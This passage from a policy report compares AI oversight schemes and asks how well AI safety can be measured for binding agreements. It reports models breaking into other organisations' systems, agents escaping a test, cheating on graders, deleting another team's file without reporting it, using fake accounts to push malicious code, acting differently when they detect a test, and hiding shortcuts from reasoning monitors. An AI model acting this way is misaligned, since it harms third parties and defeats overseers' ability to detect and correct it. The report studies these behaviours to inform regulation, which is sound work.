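| White House Accord (voluntary) | The companies | Nobody outside the companies, as far as is known | Company staff and a hired auditor | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Federal testing framework (voluntary) | Federal officials | Federal officials | Federal officials | Federal officials; not the public | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | The developer | The public sees summaries; the state receives confidential reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
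| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Nobody | The developer | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Nobody in advance, but the EU's AI Office can object | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office; the public may see summaries | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
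| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The IVO | An under secretary of commerce | The IVO | The under secretary and the developer | Up to $1 million a day if the developer breaks the act |

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

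The text takes up about a page, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases nearly all of it. Each company makes four commitments:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems.
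2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. It will have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the staff and auditors and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. For now the Accord creates no legal duty, though the companies acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

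The Accord set no deadlines, so on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The December list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the sixth company. It includes no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

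The companies apparently write the minimum internal standards themselves. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits them to having standards but doesn't name anyone who must approve them. Each company could write its own, or the six could agree on common ones at their regular meetings.

The outside audit will not necessarily correct a weak standard. Under the Accord, the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose one company requires its monitoring system to catch 80 per cent of staged hacking attempts and another requires 99 per cent. If each system exactly meets its target, both companies can receive a clean report, even though the first system misses 20 times as many attempts.

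The Accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't set auditor qualifications, define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire an auditor that helped design its controls, or keep a serious risk outside the scope of the audit. Although Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter requirements, the Accord does lack these rules.

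In the Accord's favour, its promises are specific enough for outsiders to check some of them. By January, anyone will be able to ask each company whom it has hired. No federal law requires these companies to let in an outside safety auditor, so even an audit against a company's own standard might reveal something new. But the Accord doesn't require them to publish the auditor's findings.

### The federal testing framework

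In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. The large developers welcomed the order. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", with expert advice and "broad stakeholder input".

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from people familiar with the meeting, whom Nolan (2026) cites in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

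By those accounts, a developer can voluntarily give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The model must be closed-source, meaning the company keeps the underlying model to itself. It must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the government would log access to the model and limit its use, even by the developer's own staff. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

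It is unclear how much the companies helped draft the framework. Officials spent two months developing it, and Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussions. This is evidence that a few firms heard the terms first and accepted them, but it doesn't show that they wrote them. Smaller developers still have a reasonable complaint, because customers may prefer a model that the government has reviewed. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't know whether they can submit theirs.

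The secrecy has one advantage, which is that developers can't prepare their models for tests they haven't seen. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the tests are demanding or what happens to a model that does badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, also objected, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

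### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must each publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and govern their own use of them. They must review the framework at least once a year, according to National Law Review.

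Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, since the law does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it must follow them once it has published them. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, whereas a factory could miss a Performance Track goal without any legal consequence. But that risk also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer pledges not to release any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, while another pledges only to "consider" the results. Both build and release models that complete 30 per cent. The first has broken its framework, while the second has probably complied. The first could have raised its threshold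 before the release, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, soon tried to have the law enforced. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the company's own safety commitments when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. This is a fair point, since OpenAI wrote the rules and would benefit from any ambiguity in them.

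Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) it was committed to enforcing the law, which left open whether it would pursue the complaint. No one else can bring such a case, because the law doesn't let private citizens sue for non-compliance, according to another article in the National Law Review. Intel's neighbours in Arizona had that right when Intel agreed to its limits on air pollution.

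The public also learns more about what developers promise than about their failures. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the legislative summary published by the law firm Sidley. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

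New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet. A bill in the New York State Senate would require an outside verifier to report each year on whether a large developer had complied with its framework. The developer would hire the verifier and would still write the framework.

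### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The act doesn't specify exactly how, so the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting roughly a thousand participants, including developers, who also had their own workshops with the drafters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

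Under that chapter, each company defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. For example, it might accept a model that can explain published biology but not one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company must explain why its levels are appropriate and leave a margin for error, and it can't go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. It must also use outside evaluators in most cases, but not if it can't find qualified ones or the model resembles one already shown to be safe.

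The signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do in California, but they have to defend them to the EU's AI Office. Each company sends the office its framework and a report on each model. The office doesn't license models in advance, but it can question a weak threshold. From August 2026, the act also lets the Commission demand changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than a single violation could cost in California.

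A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the act and show its compliance another way. The code gives developers a large say in the standard they are judged by, but the underlying duty is still mandatory. How demanding the code is in practice depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to reject a threshold that a company has carefully justified.

### Licensed private verifiers

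Supporters of IVOs think that governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules and that any rules would soon go out of date. They want government to set the safety outcomes and private bodies to work out how to test for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets". Under her plan, developers would have to buy oversight from competing private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its goals.

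Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version. A developer certified by an approved private body would be protected from tort liability, the ordinary duty to compensate people for harm, when its customers misused a model. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the proposal into model legislation. California's SB 813 would have offered similar protection to developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general, but it failed in the 2026 session.

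Connecticut passed a milder version in spring 2026. Under its pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Fathom has proposed something similar, a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified company took proper care, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. If a certified company's chatbot harmed a child, the court would assume the company had been careful unless the family proved otherwise.

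The federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the bill's referral to two committees that day and no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

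The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two checks. Developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. Developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an IVO to assess whether the framework was good enough. California's law and the Accord have no such check.

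To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to find every part of it adequate. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks. The developer would have to give the IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to have the findings softened before the under secretary saw them.

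The IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and could at worst cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 100, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 40, which makes it $25 billion.

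The result therefore depends on how the IVO estimates the odds and on a forecast of benefits that would probably come largely from the developer. The test also lets a large gain for a model's users outweigh a danger to people who never use it. Trades between air and water pollution raised the same problem in Project XL.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break their duties. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors aimed this clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would gain a single national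 system, but states could do less to compensate if the federal regulator proved weak.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

Under most of these proposals, the developer would choose and pay its IVO. The Institute for Law & AI regards this as the main flaw in the model, because a verifier that loses business when it is strict has a financial reason to be lenient.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly an IVO could be tempted to write a lenient report. The IVO expects to earn $10 million in profit from a developer over the next few years. If it writes a critical report, there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will switch to a competitor, an expected loss of $3 million. If it writes a lenient one, there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster will expose it and cost it its licence, which is worth $50 million, so the expected loss is only $500,000. The government would have to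 raise the chance of losing the licence above 6 per cent to make honesty more profitable.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can point to several safeguards. The under secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception would give IVOs a reason to report weaknesses. GAO, which once reviewed Project XL, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry. The bill would also forbid developers to make payment for the separate annual audit depend on its result.

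That last rule helps, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable auditor the next year. The licensing rules would do more if the under secretary rechecked a sample of each IVO's work, because lenient verifiers could then lose their licences before a disaster. The bill leaves much of this to regulations that nobody has written yet.

Supporters also argue that the alternative is worse. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom writes that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", while an IVO would run something closer to a crash test. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares IVOs to financial auditors and expresses hope that they would build expertise outside AI companies, where little exists today.

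The comparison with financial auditors also helps the critics, because companies choose and pay those auditors too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors' work. Financial auditing remains useful, but its history suggests that a verifier's concern for its reputation is not enough by itself to make its audits reliable.

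### Would insurers be better judges?

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged the danger would lose its own money, whereas an IVO might lose nothing for years. In another essay, the institute argues that insurers already act as private regulators. Reducing risk lets them charge lower premiums and attract more customers, and once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and devices that monitor how people drive.

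Insurance makes a developer bear the cost of harm only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for it. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the group's draft, which had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A developer that victims can't sue successfully has little to insure against. Mandatory insurance therefore fits badly with Ball's proposal, which would reduce developers' liability in return for certification.

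Insurers also currently know very little about AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers govern those models or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their customers' security. This weakens the case for replacing IVOs with insurers, because insurers would probably need someone like an IVO to inspect the developer. The Fortune commentary predicts that independent verification will come first and make an insurance market possible. The insurer could then choose the inspector, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

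Insurance is less effective at preventing very large disasters because policies limit what the insurer pays. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

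Trout (2024) proposed a government programme to deal with such losses. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join, and the government would cover the damage and charge each developer according to its risk. The government could then use these charges to reward safer behaviour without going through an insurer. Trout acknowledges that even a government can't pay for a catastrophe that threatens human survival. The state would also face the original problem again, because officials would need a way to measure each developer's risk before setting its charge.

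### Which of these schemes resemble Project XL?

None of the schemes in the table is a negotiated exemption like those in Project XL. The closest equivalents for AI are Utah's agreements with individual companies.

Ball's plan, SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot partly resemble the firm-by-firm experiments, because a company volunteers for scrutiny and receives a legal advantage. But the terms would be the same for every company, as they were in Performance Track, so a developer wouldn't have to negotiate its own rules with the state. Testing under the August framework is also voluntary and done one model at a time, but developers don't appear to be exempted from any rule in return.

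The laws in California and New York impose general duties, and each firm writes the content. The EU code works in much the same way, because the AI Act imposes the duty and the company sets the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would add government minimums and a verifier's judgement to this model. Under the Accord, companies also write the content, but the duty is only a promise.

General duties avoid two of Project XL's main problems. They apply to every developer above a certain size, so regulators don't have to wait for volunteers, and nobody has to spend years negotiating a separate agreement. But a company may no longer have to convince anyone that its standard is good enough. The EPA refused 3M's offer to cap solvent emissions at almost twice what its Minnesota factory released. If the factory had operated under a law like SB 53, 3M could have published that cap as its own framework and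 complied with it every year. Under a law like the EU's, a regulator could have asked 3M to justify the number. Under one like the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could have called it inadequate, although 3M might then have looked for a different verifier.

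## Can AI safety be measured well enough to write into an agreement?

Only some aspects of AI safety can be measured well enough to write into an agreement. Developers and outside testers can count how often a model cheats on set tasks, or how often an attacker gets past its safeguards, and an agreement could require those tests today. But the results are not yet a reliable limit on how a model behaves in ordinary use, because they depend heavily on which tasks the tester chooses, and newer models can often detect that they are being tested. Measures of what models can do also go out of date within months.

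Project XL's parties needed a quantity they agreed on, a stable baseline and a way for someone other than the company to check the result. 3M and the EPA argued about the baseline, but they could at least agree to measure solvent vapour in tons. The parties to an AI agreement would also have to agree on a unit for measuring safety.

### What developers and testers measure now

A capability threshold, like those that companies set under the EU code of practice, is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that companies used common types of threshold but differed in the risks they covered and the levels they set. Many thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores mean it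 has crossed one.

The best-known numerical measure of general ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time.

A misbehaviour rate is the share of test runs in which a model does something forbidden, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. A safeguard test measures how often people or programs succeed when they try to get dangerous help from a model. An incident count covers unauthorised or harmful actions that nobody planned as part of a test.

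These measures can distort one another. For example, a model that copies an answer scores as more capable than it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own tests and found models that had obtained the solution or exploited the grader instead of doing the task.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that the company runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

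OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

That uncertainty matters if whether a company has broken the agreement depends on a number. Suppose the agreement allows a model to cheat in at most 5 per cent of 125 independent runs, or six runs. A model with a true cheating rate of 4 per cent would fail by chance about 23 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 7 per cent would pass about 22 per cent of the time. More runs would reduce both errors but cost more.

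The result also depends on what the tester divides by. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages those shares across scenarios. Suppose a model goes through 25 scenarios five times each and takes 200 actions per run. It cheats in all five runs of two scenarios, in one run of five others, and never in the remaining 18. Each run with cheating includes one forbidden action.

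| What the tester counts | Calculation | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15 of 125 | 12% |
| Scenarios with any cheating | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| Runs, leaving out the two worst scenarios | 5 of 115 | 4.3% |
| Actions | 15 of 25,000 | 0.06% |

All four figures are correct, and a developer and a regulator could each choose one that supported their position. Reporters also confuse them. Faisal wrote that Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", which can't be right because 0.8 per cent of 25 scenarios is less than one scenario.

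A second benchmark shows how much the choice of tasks matters. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan had scored them equal. Nearly all of Fable's cheating came from two environments, so without those two it would have looked almost perfectly honest. The post describes its findings as very tentative because they come from a few days' research.

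A ranking of models can also reverse from one hazard to another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Safeguard test results also depend on the choice of denominator. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models break their rules, and 2.8 per cent worked. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 per cent, succeeded at least once. Even the most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3 per cent of attempts, so every model in the ranking failed at some point. A company worried about its average customer might prefer the 2.8 per cent figure, but the other two are more relevant to the risk of a weapon that one determined person could build.

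Even if a single attack is unlikely to work, repeated attempts can make success likely. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from Astra will succeed at 1.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 51 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can block a suspicious account after the first few, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

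### Counting incidents

Incident counts seem closer to what the public cares about, because they record events outside a planned test. But the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no others as serious.

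The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts and the last gives one per 120 million, although Claude's behaviour was the same in both. The last search included many transcripts from work where a break-in was unlikely, and a company could lower its rate further by adding more of them.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A regulator could count this as one incident or as 1,200.

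Public collections are broader but less reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* gathers complaints from websites and uses an AI model to label them. Its page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 unverified reports, of which the model rated 41 per cent negligible and 3.4 per cent severe. Nobody knows how many uses of AI those reports came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, so it leaves out some of the cheating METR found in its own tests.

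### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a factory's emissions don't change because there is a sensor in the chimney. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

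A model may notice a test without changing its behaviour, so the evidence on behaviour matters more. peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). This was a single task, chosen because it was likely to be revealing, but an effect that large could decide whether a model met a limit.

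OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in tests with how they handled similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. A poor score may therefore partly reflect a model's mistaken guess about what the tester wanted.

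These results mean that nobody can apply a standard correction, such as doubling every test score. By examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that estimate before relying on the audit.

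Even the organisations with the best access to AI models can disagree about why a model behaves well in a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed on whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test.

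A developer could dismiss the attack by arguing that the model thought the developer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

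Training can also make a measure misleading. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have recorded an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

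Many testers rely on that reasoning. For a July 2026 report, UK AISI measured cheating by having an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. It described the rates as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If so, a falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models are cheating less or that monitors are missing more of it.

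### How fast the baseline moves

3M's factory changed its products over several years, but AI models are changing faster. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in the two years that early Project XL agreements often took to negotiate.

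Experts who follow the measure closely have also misjudged it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor less than three months before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was already much too conservative.

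The new estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that were too hard. In a post that Understanding AI quoted, METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In that case, a model that METR put at 20 hours might really have a horizon of 9 or 46 hours. A contract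 that imposed new duties at exactly 24 hours would invite a dispute over who had timed the humans and how.

Developers have also changed their own safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tracks. It stopped tracking persuasion, preferring to handle it through its rules for models and users. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any change to its requirements, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

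Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. It also cited the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either.

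That second reason is credible, given how quickly the tests have aged. The arguments about competitors concern a safeguard's burden on the company, not whether the original threshold was set wrongly. An agreement that let a developer revise a threshold for either reason would give the regulator little to enforce, but allowing no revision would soon bind everyone to an obsolete test.

### Why developers have to be involved

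Outsiders often can't run the most useful comparison, between tests and real use, on their own. Hsu and Arnesen could do it because OpenAI holds the records of real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of another Anthropic model appeared only during later monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that tests before release are necessary but should carry less weight than staged release and continuous monitoring, both of which developers control.

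Developers also know which of their tests have stopped working. A regulator who wrote a benchmark into law might keep requiring it after every model had passed, or after the answers had leaked into training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent such leaks. A bad metric from an independent body can do as much harm as one the company chose for its own convenience, because developers would spend effort on scoring well on it.

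But companies can give an evaluator access without controlling its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and some private information. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge.

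Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own search. While assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts it had missed.

The arrangement is weakest at publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list much of what they covered, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as Intel's neighbours had to trust Intel's figures.

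### Which measures could bind a developer now?

An agreement can already require a company to run named tests, keep complete logs and report incidents. A court can establish whether the company ran a test or deleted a transcript without having to decide how safe the model is. The agreement would have to define an incident and specify which records the company must search. Setting a maximum number of incidents would be a mistake for now, because a company could stay under it by searching less.

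Safeguard tests come closest to producing a number that an agreement could enforce. The agreement could specify what help the model must refuse, how many attempts the attackers get, and how much time and skill they have. An outside tester could then run the attacks on the version that customers use. A pass would show only that the model had resisted that amount of effort, and the terms would need regular updating as attackers found new methods.

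Cheating rates could support a coarse limit. Gray Swan's results can distinguish a model that cheats in half its runs from one that rarely cheats, but not a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs from one that cheats in 7 per cent. Detection is improving. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that software can record whether a model took one, which avoids relying on human or AI judges, who may be wrong. But a planted opportunity covers only the kinds of cheating its designer thought of, and a model may recognise it as bait. A high rate should therefore count against a model much more than a low rate counts in its favour.

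Capability thresholds can be used to trigger closer examination if the parties expect to replace the tests every few months and allow for a wide margin of error. They are too imprecise to be the basis for a fine.

A general promise that a model is "aligned", meaning that it will behave as its developer intends, is not yet suitable as a binding term. No test yet produces an alignment score that is valid both in the laboratory and in ordinary use, and the developers and government testers who have studied the scores most closely still disagree about why they are improving.

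## Which lessons apply to AI oversight, and what design would follow from them?

AI oversight shares Project XL's unclear definition of success, its weak evidence and some of its legal uncertainty. It mostly avoids the cost of negotiating with each firm, because the main laws impose the same duties on every large developer. A regulator that does make individual agreements could avoid several of the EPA's mistakes. It could set the baseline before talks begin, have outsiders choose and measure the metrics, and decide in advance what results would lead it to extend or end each exemption. It would still struggle to run a conclusive experiment on the developers themselves, because there are so few.

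### Which of Project XL's problems recur?

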